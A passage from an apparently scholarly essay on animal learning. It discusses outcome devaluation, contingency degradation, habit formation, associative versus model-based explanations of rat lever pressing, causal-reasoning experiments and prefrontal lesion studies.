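Suppose an experimenter divides a 20-minute session into 1,200 seconds, and a rat presses in 400 of them. Each second with a press has a 5 per cent chance of bringing a pellet, and no pellets come in the other seconds. ΔP is 0.05, and the rat gets about 20 pellets, all of which it would lose if it stopped pressing.

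The experimenter now adds free pellets in 5 per cent of the seconds without a press. Pressing still earns about 20 pellets, so a habit that grows whenever food follows a press should stay as strong as before. But the 800 seconds without a press now yield about 40 more, and ΔP is 0.05 minus 0.05, or zero. The rat will get about 60 pellets whether it presses all the time or never, so a rat that believed pressing got it more food should give up that belief. As in Kamin's experiment, the number of pairings stays the same but the information they carry changes.

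In 1986, Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar solution and the other for pellets. Once the rats were responding at a steady rate, the experimenters also began giving them one of the two rewards for free. The rats cut down on the action that earned that reward and kept up the other one. Blaisdell adds that in some experiments the free food reduces both actions, perhaps because a rat that is eating can't also press, but it still reduces the matching action more.

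A rat that gets free pellets on top of the ones it earns eats a lot of pellets and may grow tired of them. The drop in pressing would then reflect a weaker desire for pellets and would not be evidence about the rat's beliefs.

A 1998 experiment by Dickinson, Squire and colleagues avoids this difficulty. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes it. Rats first earned 120 pellets on each of two levers. Sugar solution then began to arrive every 30 seconds on average without the rats having to press, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Both levers still produced pellets. The rats came to press the delaying lever less than the other. Any change in their appetite for pellets or sugar would have affected pressing on both levers equally, so the rats must have learned something about the effect of pressing the delaying lever.

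Rescorla (1996), in *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments*, discusses experiments in which an action stopped bringing its usual outcome or began to bring a different one. Devaluing the original outcome still made rats perform the action less often afterwards. This seems to count against belief, because if the rats had believed that pressing brought pellets, one might expect them to have dropped the belief by then. Rescorla considers whether the link had weakened and then recovered during the days that devaluation takes, but concludes, as in his title, that it remained functional. People, too, remember outcomes that an action no longer brings. Someone who knows that a vending machine used to sell chocolate but has been empty for a week may still try it occasionally, and will do so less often after losing their taste for chocolate. Remembering what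 an action used to do isn't irrational, provided that one also takes newer evidence into account.

### How a rat could find out that pressing works

Before 1981, several researchers had tried outcome devaluation on lever pressing and failed. Perez and Dickinson point out that these studies all used interval schedules, on which a press brings food only if enough time has passed since the last food. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of bringing food.

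The schedules differ in what happens when a rat works harder. If B is the number of presses per minute and Y the number of pellets per minute, then on a ratio schedule

Y = n × B

where n is the chance that a press pays. For interval schedules, Perez and Dickinson give a widely used approximation:

Y = B / (t × B + a)

Here t is the average time before another pellet becomes available, and a is a constant that depends on the set-up. The table shows the results if n is 0.1, t is one minute and a is 1.

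| Presses per minute | Pellets per minute, ratio schedule | Pellets per minute, interval schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.98 |

On the ratio schedule, a rat that presses four times as fast gets four times as much food. On the interval schedule it gets hardly any more, so a rat that always presses fairly fast has little evidence that its pressing affects how much food it gets.

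In 1983, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared ratio and interval schedules while matching the probability that a press would produce food. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in rats trained on the ratio schedule but not in rats trained on the interval schedule. The result was the same when they instead matched how often food came. The probability of food after a press therefore doesn't explain the difference, which seems to depend on whether the rat had experienced getting more food when it pressed more.

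Interval schedules also reward rats for pausing between presses, but an experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) makes it unlikely that this is why rats trained on such schedules fail to respond to devaluation. Rats trained on two levers, each with its own food and its own interval schedule, did respond to devaluation, even when only one lever was present in the test. Rats trained on only one lever, with the same schedule, did not. A rat with two levers regularly spends time away from each, so it learns that the food from a lever stops when it isn't pressing there.

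People judge causes in a similar way. In a 2001 study by Reed, participants pressed the space bar in an investment game to bring about an outcome. They rated pressing as a more effective cause on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, even when Reed had matched the probability or the rate of the outcome. Ratio schedules therefore lead people to judge an action as more effective, and they also make rats' pressing depend on the value of food. This is the best reason to compare what the rats learn with a belief, although it doesn't show in what form they store it.

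### Learning what to want

When experimenters change an outcome's value with poison or a large meal, the animal consumes the outcome. Changing what the animal's body needs, without that experience, can fail to change which action it chooses. In Dickinson and Dawson's experiments of 1988 and 1989, hungry rats learned one action for sugar water and another for dry food pellets. In a later test, when the rats were thirsty and received neither outcome, they favoured the action for sugar water only if they had already consumed both outcomes while thirsty.

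*Animal emotion* describes a matching result for hunger, which Balleine found in 1992. Rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for a new food. When Balleine later made some of them hungry and tested them without food, they pressed no more than the rats that were still not hungry. Hungry rats did press more if they had already eaten the food while hungry.

Dickinson and Balleine (1994) conclude in *Motivational control of goal-directed action* that hunger and thirst don't directly set the outcome values that guide goal-directed actions. The animal has to learn what an outcome is worth in a given state by consuming it in that state, a process they call incentive learning.

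If this account is right, a desire is different from a bodily need. A thirsty rat needs water, but until it has drunk sugar water while thirsty, it doesn't want sugar water any more than it did when it wasn't thirsty. Its desire is for a particular thing and can be out of date, much as a belief can. Similarly, a man who has lost his taste for coffee during an illness may walk to the café as usual and discover that he no longer likes it only when he takes a sip.

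Poison can work in the same way. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes two accounts of what a rat learns when sugar solution makes it ill. The rat may learn at once that sugar signals illness, so it should immediately stop working for sugar. Or the illness may only change how sugar will taste, so the rat has to taste it again before it can stop wanting it. In several experiments where rats were made ill only once, only those that had tasted the sugar again pressed less in the test.

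Rescorla disagreed. In his experiments, published in 1992 and 1994, a single illness reduced the action that had earned the food, even though the rats had not tasted the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the apparatus explained the difference. Their own rats usually had to press the lever and then push open a flap to reach the food, and flap pushing had always fallen straight away. Rescorla's rats had no flap, so their presses came directly before the food.

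Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence. Half had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and half had to do the reverse. The rats first earned water this way, and then earned sugar solution in a single session. Immediately after that session, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to give them an aversion to sugar. The next day, when the actions brought no reward, the first eight rats performed the second action less than the others did, but they performed the first action just as often.

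In a second experiment, all the rats became ill right after the session. Half then tasted sugar solution again, while the rest had water. Tasting it again reduced the first action but did not affect the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a Pavlovian process that responds to illness at once influences an action right next to the reward, while an action further away depends on a value that the rat has to learn by tasting.

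A tester can easily get a false negative. Someone who made these rats ill once and then measured only the first action would have found no effect and might have attributed that to habit, when the rats only needed to taste the sugar again. The animal should therefore always have a chance to consume the outcome in its new state before the test. Procedures that repeat the illness several times, like Adams and Dickinson's, already provide this because the rat tastes the food again each time.

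Blaisdell blames the early failures of outcome devaluation on the lack of such experience, while Perez and Dickinson blame interval schedules. Each could be right about different experiments. On either explanation, the early researchers got negative results from animals that would have passed a better test.

### Habits after long training

In 1982, Adams asked whether practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit, in experiments that Nelson describes in detail. In the first, rats earned either 100 or 500 food rewards, one for each lever press. Adams then gave half the rats in each group an aversion to the food and tested all the rats without giving them any. The aversion reduced pressing in the rats that had earned 100 rewards but made no difference in those that had earned 500.

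The heavily trained rats did dislike the food. When pressing produced food again, all the rats with an aversion pressed less than the others, however long they had been trained. So the heavily trained rats had been pressing for food they no longer wanted, and pressed less only once it arrived.

Adams went on to vary the number of presses, the number of rewards and the spacing of the sessions.

| Training | Did the aversion reduce pressing in the test? |
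|---|---|
| 100 rewards, one per press | yes |
| 500 rewards, one per press | no |
| 100 rewards for about 500 presses, over 2 days | yes |
| 100 rewards for about 500 presses, over 10 days | no |
| 500 rewards on a ratio schedule | no |
| 100 rewards for pressing, with many free rewards in between | no |

Repetition alone can't be the explanation, because the rats in the third row had pressed about as often as those in the second. The rats in the last row are the most puzzling. They had earned no more food by pressing than rats that passed the test, but had eaten far more of it while the lever was out of reach, so it seems odd to call their pressing a habit formed by practice. Perhaps they had learned from the free food that food doesn't depend on pressing, in which case their result has more to do with belief than with practice.

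Dickinson proposed in 1985 that a rat's pressing stops depending on the value of the food when the rat no longer experiences pressing and food varying together, whatever the amount of training. Long practice leads to this because the rat comes to press at a steady rate and food comes at a steady rate. This would explain why a short period on an interval schedule can have the same effect as a long period of other training. Nelson's experiments support the idea, since the rats' pressing depended on the value of the food again when Nelson changed the schedule or the size of the reward after long training.

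Long practice can also make rats less responsive to a change in what an action does. In the 1998 experiment with the delaying lever, rats that had earned 360 pellets on each lever, instead of 120, pressed the delaying lever as much as the other. So an action that would have met both of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria early in training can fail both after enough practice.

Such a habit can involve accurate choices. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press one lever at one signal and a different lever at another. The experimenters then gave some of the rats an aversion to the food. These rats still chose the right lever for each signal and pressed as much as rats without the aversion. They pressed less only once they received the food again. By this test, the rats' current desires did not affect their pressing, though an observer might well have concluded from their accuracy that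 they knew what they were doing.

Long training doesn't always produce habits, though. In *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (1985), Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to perform two actions for the same food, one with much more training than the other, and a third action for a different food. When they devalued the shared food, the rats reduced the two actions equally. Dickinson's proposal can accommodate this, because a rat that moves between several actions keeps seeing what happens when it stops doing one of them.

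Other exceptions are harder to explain. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, habits developed in rats that worked for sugar but not in rats that worked for grain pellets, although both groups had pressed the lever at similar rates. Each group had only five rats. In *Male DAT Val559 Mice Exhibit Compulsive Behavior under Devalued Reward Conditions*, normal mice still responded to devaluation after training on an interval schedule that had produced habits in a different strain.

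Habits have proved still harder to produce in people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit and colleagues (2018) knew of only one published demonstration in people, and they reported five failed attempts of their own to produce habits by long training, including two attempts to repeat that demonstration. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, however, describes the loss of sensitivity after long training as repeatedly replicated in both animals and humans. People surely have habits, since they sometimes drive to work by mistake on a day off. Laboratory training may be too short to create them, or people in an experiment may pay too much attention to what they are doing.

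An animal can fail the test because it has been trained for a long time. Adams's heavily trained rats pressed for food they disliked, although other rats passed after 100 rewards. A tester who saw only heavily trained animals could easily and wrongly conclude that the species has no beliefs about its actions. Ideally, the tester would train the animal briefly, on a ratio schedule or with a choice of actions, and let it taste the outcome again before the test.

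### Beyond rats

Perez and Dickinson note that devaluation also changes what monkeys and people do. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) reports that mice pass the test too, even when their heads are held still as they press a lever for a flavoured drink. After limited training, the mice pressed less if they had just spent 45 minutes with the flavour they worked for than if they had spent that time with another flavour.

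In *Outcome Expectations Drive Learned Behaviour in Larval Drosophila* (2006), Gerber and Hendel taught fruit fly larvae that an odour went with sugar. The larvae later crawled towards the odour on a surface without sugar, but not on one that already held as much sugar as they had learned to expect. This is a little like meeting the desire criterion, because the larvae acted on what they had learned only when there was something to gain. However, the sugar was present during the test, so it could have suppressed the crawling directly, much as Tolman's sunflower seed could have weakened a habit. The larvae had also learned only that the odour signalled sugar, and the experiment did not test whether they had learned that crawling would get them to it.

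## Whether an associative mechanism can pass the tests

Habits as Thorndike described them can't explain why rats work less for a food they have come to dislike. Several other mechanisms can, and some consist of little more than links between ideas and a record of what the animal likes. A rat that passes the test by working less may therefore have beliefs and desires, or it may have only associations.

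### A lever, a chain and three mechanisms

Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever brings a pellet 80 per cent of the time and that pulling a chain brings sugar water equally often. Each outcome is worth 1 to the rat. While the lever and chain are out of reach, an experimenter puts the rat off pellets, so their value falls to 0. The experimenter then makes the lever and chain available again.

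A model-free learner, such as the Q-learner at the fork, stores one number for each action and changes it only after performing that action. Training has brought both numbers to 0.8, the average reward, so the learner still values pressing at 0.8 after the food it earns has lost its value. If the experimenter withholds both foods during the test, the two numbers fall together. They differ only once the foods return, because pressing then earns a food worth 0 and pulling earns one worth 1. Adams's heavily trained rats behaved like this, pressing as usual until the unwanted food arrived.

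A model-based learner works out each value when it chooses:

value of an action = P(outcome given the action) × current value of the outcome

Pressing is now worth 0.8 × 0 = 0, while pulling is still worth 0.8. The learner can calculate this without pressing.

An associative learner might do neither of these things. Suppose training has linked the idea of pellets to pressing and the idea of sugar water to pulling, each with a strength of 0.8, and that an outcome comes to the rat's mind as strongly as the rat wants it. If the rat wants sugar water with a strength of 1 and no longer wants pellets, the idea of sugar water excites pulling at 0.8. Pellets don't come to mind, so nothing excites pressing.

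| Mechanism | What it stores | Tendency to press, before and after | Tendency to pull, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | a value for each action | 0.8, then 0.8 | 0.8, then 0.8 |
| Model-based | what each action leads to, and what each outcome is worth | 0.8, then 0 | 0.8, then 0.8 |
| Associative chain | links from outcomes to actions, and how much it wants each outcome | 0.8, then 0 | 0.8, then 0.8 |

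Outcome devaluation can't distinguish the model-based learner from the associative chain because both end up with the same numbers, even though the chain never computes the outcome of pressing.

Model-free and model-based learning also overlap. Verschure and colleagues call a strict distinction misleading, because both kinds of learner depend on a learned representation of the situations they can be in. The model-free learner in the example treats being sick of pellets and being keen on them as the same situation. If it distinguished them, and had once pressed the lever while sick of pellets, it would already have stored a low value for pressing in that situation and would pass the test. A tester should therefore make sure that the animal has never performed the action in its new state before the test.

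### Links from outcomes and links from actions

In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, de Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue that associative models can capture the psychology of belief and desire. They consider two kinds of model. In an outcome-to-response model, the thought of a goal calls to mind the action that has brought it about before, so someone who wants tea reaches for the kettle. In a response-to-outcome model, the thought of an action brings its outcome to mind. For example, someone at a junction thinks of turning left, pictures the traffic there, and turns right instead.

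The models come from different fields. According to *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* (2018), psychologists who study people have mostly asked how the thought of an effect, such as a sight or sound, leads to the right movement. Researchers who study animal learning have mostly used food as the effect and asked whether the action also depends on the food's current value.

Links from outcomes to responses can explain Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer. A rat first hears a sound that signals pellets while no lever is present. When it later hears the sound with both a lever and a chain in reach, it tends to favour the lever, though it has never pressed the lever during that sound before. On this account, the sound makes the rat think of pellets, and that thought prompts it to press. Researchers dispute whether people show the effect for the same reason, because a signal for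 an outcome might also lead them to think that working for it will succeed.

Response-to-outcome links explain devaluation without assuming anything about which outcomes come to mind. The thought of pressing activates the idea of pellets with a strength of 0.8, and the idea of pellets activates a value system in proportion to how much the rat wants them. The product of the two determines how strongly the rat presses, which is the same calculation the model-based learner uses. The following cases show where the two directions of link differ.

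| Situation | Model-free | Outcome to response | Response to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pellets are now worth 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Pellets are now worth 0, but one lies in full view | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pellets are still worth 1, but half of all presses have also brought a shock worth −2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

In the second case, the sight of the pellet makes the rat think of pellets whether it wants them or not, and the link from pellets to pressing then excites pressing. In the third, thinking about pellets excites pressing regardless of the shock. Thinking about the shock would excite pressing further, because the shock would be linked to pressing too. A theorist can fix this by letting unwanted outcomes inhibit the actions linked to them. The response-to-outcome model doesn't need this fix, but it does need something else to make the rat think of pressing first. Some theories combine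 the two models for reasons like this. *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* names recent versions of the "associative-cybernetic model", which have both an outcome-to-response route and a response-to-outcome route.

### A link that tracks the effect of acting

An associative link from a response to an outcome can meet the belief criterion, because it can track whether acting makes a difference. It does so if its strength changes according to the Rescorla-Wagner rule and the surroundings count as a cue.

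In the earlier example of contingency degradation, the rat earned a pellet in 5 per cent of the seconds in which it pressed.

1. In seconds without a press, the box is the only cue, so its strength settles at the chance of a pellet without pressing.
2. In seconds with a press, the box and the press are both present, so their strengths together settle at the chance of a pellet with pressing.
3. The strength of the press alone is therefore the second chance minus the first, which is ΔP.

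Before the free pellets begin, the box has a strength of 0 and the press has a strength of 0.05. Once free pellets come in 5 per cent of the seconds without a press, the box rises to 0.05 and the press falls to 0. The box blocks the press, just as the noise blocked the light in Kamin's experiment. The rule that made blocking look unlike belief also makes the strength of a link reflect what an action achieves, at least when the animal spends enough time both acting and not acting.

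An outcome-to-response link does less well. If its strength follows the proportion of pellets that came with a press, it falls only from 1 to one-third, since the rat earned 20 of its 60 pellets. Each free pellet should also set off pressing by reminding the rat of the outcome. Colwill and Rescorla's rats instead reduced the action that earned the same food they were getting free, which fits a response-to-outcome link more easily.

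### Is such a link a rival to belief?

A rat with a response-to-outcome link and a value system can meet both of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria. One can conclude from this either that associations explain the rat's behaviour and talk of belief is unnecessary, or that the link is the rat's belief and the value its desire.

The case for the second conclusion rests on what the link and the value do. The link can be wrong and changes in response to error, like the expectation in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The value marks an outcome as worth seeking, which nothing in that rule does. Together they produce the action that would make sense for an animal with that belief and that desire. People have beliefs even though nerve cells store them, and a link may be how a rat stores one. On this view, "association" and "belief" can describe the same thing in different ways, just as "a magnetised patch on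 a disk" and "last year's accounts" can both describe what is in a computer.

The value system is essential to this case. In *Associations do not energize behavior*, Eder and Dignath (2021) revisit the psychologist Kurt Lewin's century-old argument that links between stimuli and responses don't motivate behaviour. They conclude that his criticism still stands and that a broad range of modern theories supports it. If they are right, links alone can't replace belief and desire together as an explanation of behaviour, because something in the system also has to play the part of desire.

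The argument against an associative mechanism is that its link makes the thought of pellets follow the thought of pressing, but doesn't by itself represent pressing as the cause of pellets. A gardener who always carries an umbrella when rain is forecast would form a similar link from carrying the umbrella to rain. With only that link and a liking for rain, the gardener would pick up the umbrella to bring rain. Real gardeners don't do this, because they believe that carrying an umbrella goes with rain but doesn't cause it.

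Error correction can prevent this mistake in some cases. If the forecast is among the cues, it becomes the predictor of rain and blocks the link between the umbrella and rain. But this works only when the learner has noticed the common cause. Even when a link's strength matches the effect of acting, it is the same kind of link as one between lightning and thunder, which nobody could use to make thunder. Savanah adds in *Can Rats Reason?* that attributing reasoning to rats is a significant step, because it would imply that they have concepts.

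Dickinson takes a position between these. According to Blaisdell, he holds that associative learning can give an animal causal beliefs that are distinct from associations, and that these beliefs then control action through practical inference. On this view, the rat would acquire its knowledge by association, but the knowledge itself need not consist of associations.

For the modest kind of belief that the two criteria define, the view that the link realises a belief seems better than its rival, because the rival explanation has to include everything that made the belief useful in explaining the action. But the objection about causes works well against any richer claim. It also suggests testing whether an animal treats an event it caused differently from the same event when it merely happens, as an animal that represents causes should.

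### Seeing a tone and making one

Observation alone often can't reveal what causes what. Blaisdell describes an experiment by Gopnik and colleagues in which four-year-olds watched two puppets, X and Y, move together. The children knew that one was "special" and made the other move. They then saw the experimenter move Y by hand while X stayed still. When asked which puppet was special, 78 per cent chose X. Either puppet could have been causing the joint movement, but X's staying still when Y was moved by hand suggested that Y wasn't the cause.

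Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006), in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, looked for something similar in rats. A light came before a tone in one session and before food in another. If the rats treated the light as a cause of both, they should have taken a tone as a sign that the light had occurred and that food was due. The rats were then given a new lever. Pressing it turned on the tone for half of them, while for the others the lever did nothing and the tone came regardless.

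Some invented figures show why this should matter to a rat that reasons about causes. Suppose the light comes on in one minute out of ten and always produces the tone, which otherwise sounds in only one minute out of fifty. When the tone sounds, the probability that the light has occurred is:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.85

If the rat has just produced the tone itself, the tone is no longer evidence of the light, and the probability goes back to 0.1. Similarly, a doorbell chime suggests a visitor unless you have just pressed the bell yourself. A rat that has only associations from the tone to the light and from the light to food should expect food equally whether or not it produced the tone.

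Blaisdell and colleagues counted how often the rats put their noses into the food tray during the sound.

| Training | Fewer visits to the tray when the rat had made the sound itself? |
|---|---|
| Light then tone, and light then food | yes |
| Tone then light, and light then food | no |
| Noise at the same time as food | no |
| Tone and light apart, and light then food | the tone did not send the rats to the tray |

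The second row matters as much as the first because, if the tone causes the light, making the tone should bring on both the light and the food, no matter who makes it. Blaisdell and colleagues concluded that rats can predict the results of intervening after only watching, and that existing associative theories couldn't explain this. The evidence was not overwhelming, since in the comparison with the noise, the interaction their argument depended on only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = .05).

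The experiment also doesn't test the two criteria. In a 1979 study by Holland, which Blaisdell's later chapter describes, rats came to approach the food tray during a tone that signalled food, even though doing so cancelled the food. Visiting the tray during a tone is a reaction much like the pigeon's pecking. It may show what a rat expects, but not that the rat goes there because of a belief about what this achieves.

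In that chapter, Blaisdell himself suggests how associations could explain the rats' behaviour. Rats have produced effects by moving since birth, and their deliberate movements come with distinctive sensations. A rat that feels those sensations just before a tone may generalise from past cases and treat the tone as another effect of its own action. Blaisdell regards "causal reasoning" as a description of what the rats work out, which leaves open whether they do so by association.

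### Busy at the lever

Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, offered a much simpler explanation. The lever and the food tray were in different places, so a rat that had just pressed the lever and kept handling it had less time to visit the tray. The researchers repeated two of the original experiments and recorded lever presses during the sounds as well as tray visits. Rats visited the tray less in the conditions where they pressed the lever more.

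Dwyer and colleagues could not reproduce the crucial pattern, in which making the sound reduced visits only after training with the light as a common cause. In *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, Dwyer and Burgess (2011) acknowledge that this failure weakens the evidence for causal reasoning, though Leising and colleagues had reported more favourable results in 2008. They also acknowledge that it prevented Dwyer and colleagues from testing whether competition between responses explains the pattern. That explanation requires competition to be stronger after one kind of training than after another, and Dwyer and colleagues knew of no experiment that had measured this.

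Dwyer and Burgess also concede that competition doesn't refute the original claim. Someone who has turned on a sprinkler at the front of the house can't be fetching in the washing at the back, but they may still understand why the windows are wet. Dwyer and Burgess favour the associative explanation because of Morgan's Canon, which, for the reasons Heyes gave, is weak support. They also note that the Canon is difficult to apply here. Kutlu and Schmajuk reproduced the results with an associative model, but it combines so many simple mechanisms that its predictions can only be worked out by simulation, and it isn't obvious that many lower processes are simpler than a few higher ones.

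Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, trained 20 rats with a light that came before a burst of noise and, in other sessions, before food. They measured behaviour more closely than the original study had, recording it every tenth of a second, including before the noise began. As in the original study, rats that had produced the noise visited the tray less during it than the other rats did. But in the ten seconds before the noise, they had visited the tray more than the others.

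Neither earlier explanation predicts that. A rat can't discount a noise that hasn't happened yet, and handling the lever can't interfere with visits that come first. Competition also doesn't explain the timing well. A model that simply delayed the rats' visits needed a delay of about 14 seconds to fit the data, although the lever was only about five centimetres from the tray. Bowers and Timberlake propose that nosing the tray and grabbing the lever are successive steps in a rat's feeding behaviour, like searching for prey and then seizing it. On their account, a rat that has just grabbed the lever is past the searching stage, whatever sound follows.

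Their best evidence is that the rats whose lever did nothing also visited the tray more often just before touching the lever and less often just afterwards. So visits can drop after a press without the rat inferring anything about the noise. But each rat that could produce the noise did so only two to nine times. The feeding model also had five adjustable parameters, while the model of reduced expectation had one, although the feeding model still scored better after a standard penalty for the extra flexibility. And Bowers and Timberlake didn't include rats trained with the noise before the light, so they didn't explain why that training had made a difference in the original study.

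They also raise a problem in the logic of the original. The tone is evidence of food only if the rat doesn't know whether the light has come on. If the rat can see that the light is off, it should expect nothing from the tone, whoever made it. Blaisdell's group had partly dealt with this. Dwyer and Burgess recount that rats in a pilot study ignored a tone that had come before the light, but that such rats responded to it in later experiments, where the bulb was removed before the test. But the missing bulb could have changed the rats' reaction for other reasons. In another 2018 paper, Bowers and Timberlake criticise Leising and colleagues for assuming that rats take a new event to be the cause of whatever follows it, and say the results could be explained by some stimuli being more noticeable than others.

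Polack and colleagues (2013), in *Associative foundation of causal learning in rats*, measured the action itself, pressing a lever, instead of visits to the tray. Each press produced a harmless sound. When the experimenters then paired that sound with something unpleasant, the rats pressed less. They didn't press less if, after the pairing, the experimenters had made the unpleasant event milder for them or repeatedly played the sound by itself. Further experiments indicated that the drop was goal-directed and not purely a Pavlovian reaction.

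This is stronger evidence about action than the 2006 result. The rats had never experienced the unpleasant event after pressing, so they had to combine what they had learned about pressing and the sound with what they had learned about the sound and the event. But a chain of two associations can produce the same behaviour. If pressing activates the idea of the sound with strength 0.8, the sound activates the idea of the event with strength 0.8, and the event has a value of −1, then pressing has a value of 0.8 × 0.8 × −1 = −0.64. Removing the second association or making the event neutral brings that value to 0. Polack and colleagues conclude that, to the extent that such behaviour suggests causal reasoning, causal reasoning can rest on association.

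### What a pass and a failure license

If an animal passes a devaluation test with good controls, we may conclude that it has stored which outcome goes with which action, and that its action depends on the outcome's current value to it. A model-free learner that hasn't acted in the new state before couldn't pass, but a learner with an outcome-to-response link could, even though that link carries no information that the action causes the outcome. Showing that the animal meets the belief criterion therefore still requires a test such as contingency degradation. An animal that passes both tests can be said to have an instrumental belief and a desire in Heyes and Dickinson's sense, whether or not associative links implement them.

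More impressive behaviour doesn't necessarily rule out more explanations. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018) reports simulations of experiments in which orangutans, bonobos and ravens had seemed to plan ahead. In the simulated learner, value passes back from later situations to earlier ones, as in Hull's maze, and the results matched key patterns in the animals' behaviour. The paper claims only that nobody can yet rule out an associative explanation of these studies, and it doesn't show how ravens plan.

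We can conclude less from a failure than from a pass. A failure shows that this action, after this training, didn't depend on the outcome's current value. It doesn't show that the learner is model-free. The model-based learner in the first example would also fail if it hadn't yet found out that it now disliked pellets, because it would multiply 0.8 by the old value of 1 and press as before. An animal may also control its actions in several ways at once, as Balleine and colleagues' rats seemed to when a single illness reduced only the second of their two actions.

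If an animal fails the test by continuing to press, the tester can conclude that desire doesn't influence the action only after checking, as Adams did, that the animal knows the outcome's new value. Continued pressing doesn't show that the animal lacks the belief as well, because the animal may still have stored what the action brings.

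## What measurements inside the system add to behaviour

In the lever-and-chain example, outcome devaluation can't distinguish the model-based learner from the learner with only associative links. Measurements inside the system can help, provided the rival explanations differ on what is there or on what changing it would do.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) gives a good example of two explanations that predict the same behaviour. In 1967, Seligman and Maier gave dogs uncontrollable shocks, and the dogs later failed to escape other shocks that they could have ended. For decades, psychologists' explanation was that the dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference. But passivity might be an animal's default reaction to prolonged shock, which it learns to suppress if it finds it has control.

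In 2005, Amat and colleagues silenced an area at the front of the brain in rats while the rats were ending shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but in a new task the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control. If passivity had to be learned, silencing the area should not have made these rats passive, because they had control over the shocks. The result fits the idea that the area normally suppresses passivity, and Maier and Seligman concluded that passivity is the default.

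### Brain damage that separates actions from habits

Researchers have used brain damage in a similar way to study lever pressing. In 1998, Balleine and Dickinson linked the prefrontal cortex near the midline of a rat's brain to learning which action brings which outcome. Killcross and Coutureau (2003), in *Coordination of actions and habits in the medial prefrontal cortex of rats*, compared two neighbouring parts of this region, the prelimbic and the infralimbic cortex:

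1. Before any training, they injected a toxin that kills nerve cells into the prelimbic cortex of 11 rats and the infralimbic cortex of another 11. Ten control rats had a similar operation without the toxin.
2. Every rat learned to press one lever for one food in one box, and another lever for a different food in a second box. It earned about 500 rewards on the first lever and 50 on the second.
3. The rat ate one of the foods freely for an hour and then went straight to each lever in turn, with no food coming from either. Two days later, the experimenters repeated the test with the other food.

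The researchers examined the brains afterwards and found the damage in the intended place in 10 of the prelimbic rats and 7 of the infralimbic rats. The table shows whether these rats and the controls pressed a lever less after eating the food that lever had earned than after eating the other food.

| Rats | Lever with 50 rewards | Lever with about 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Control | yes | no |
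| Prelimbic damage | no | no |
| Infralimbic damage | yes | yes |

The control rats formed a habit only after long training, as Adams's rats had. Rats with prelimbic damage ignored the value of the food even after brief training, and rats with infralimbic damage still responded to it after long training. By the end of training all three groups were pressing at similar rates, about 15 times a minute on the well-practised lever and 8 on the other, so the damage hadn't simply made some rats press less.

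The two levers differed in reward schedule as well as amount of training. For most of its training, the well-practised lever rewarded presses on an interval schedule, which encourages habits. After the first lessons, the other lever always used a ratio schedule. The schedule may therefore have contributed to the controls' habit, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the groups, since they all had the same training.

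Other researchers have found a matching division deeper in the brain, in the striatum. According to *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity*, damage to the dorsomedial striatum, nearer the midline, prevents animals from adjusting to changes in an outcome's value or in whether the action brings it. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, further out, prevents habits from forming. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* credits much of this work to Yin and colleagues and describes a strong consensus on both findings. The prelimbic cortex and the dorsomedial striatum are connected, as one would expect if they work together, but *Goals and Habits in the Brain* reports that nobody has found a direct connection from the infralimbic cortex to the dorsolateral striatum.

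### What damage can't show

Killcross and Coutureau operated on the prelimbic cortex before training, so their results don't show that the rat keeps its knowledge of what pressing does there. The rats may have needed that area only to learn. *Coordination des actions et des habitudes* describes experiments that switched the area off temporarily, which indicated that it is crucial for acquiring goal-directed pressing, but only for a time. *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour* (Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues, 2009) also describes its role as transient.

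Damage elsewhere can have the same effect. In *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions*, undamaged mice trained on a ratio schedule pressed less for a food they had just eaten. Mice with damage to the premotor cortex, an area involved in preparing movements, did not press less, although they had eaten about as much beforehand. Verschure and colleagues argue that goal-directed choice depends on several brain areas working together, not on a single "goal nucleus".

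The two criteria for goal-directed action may also depend on different tissue. Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, damaged the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes both of the areas that Killcross and Coutureau studied, and found that the region wasn't critical for adjusting to a change in what an action brings. This is hard to reconcile with Balleine and Dickinson's finding. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* sensibly advises researchers to limit their conclusions to the manipulation they performed. Killcross and Coutureau changed only the value of the food, so their experiment doesn't show how the damage affected the rats' knowledge of whether pressing worked.

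### Bringing a habit back under control

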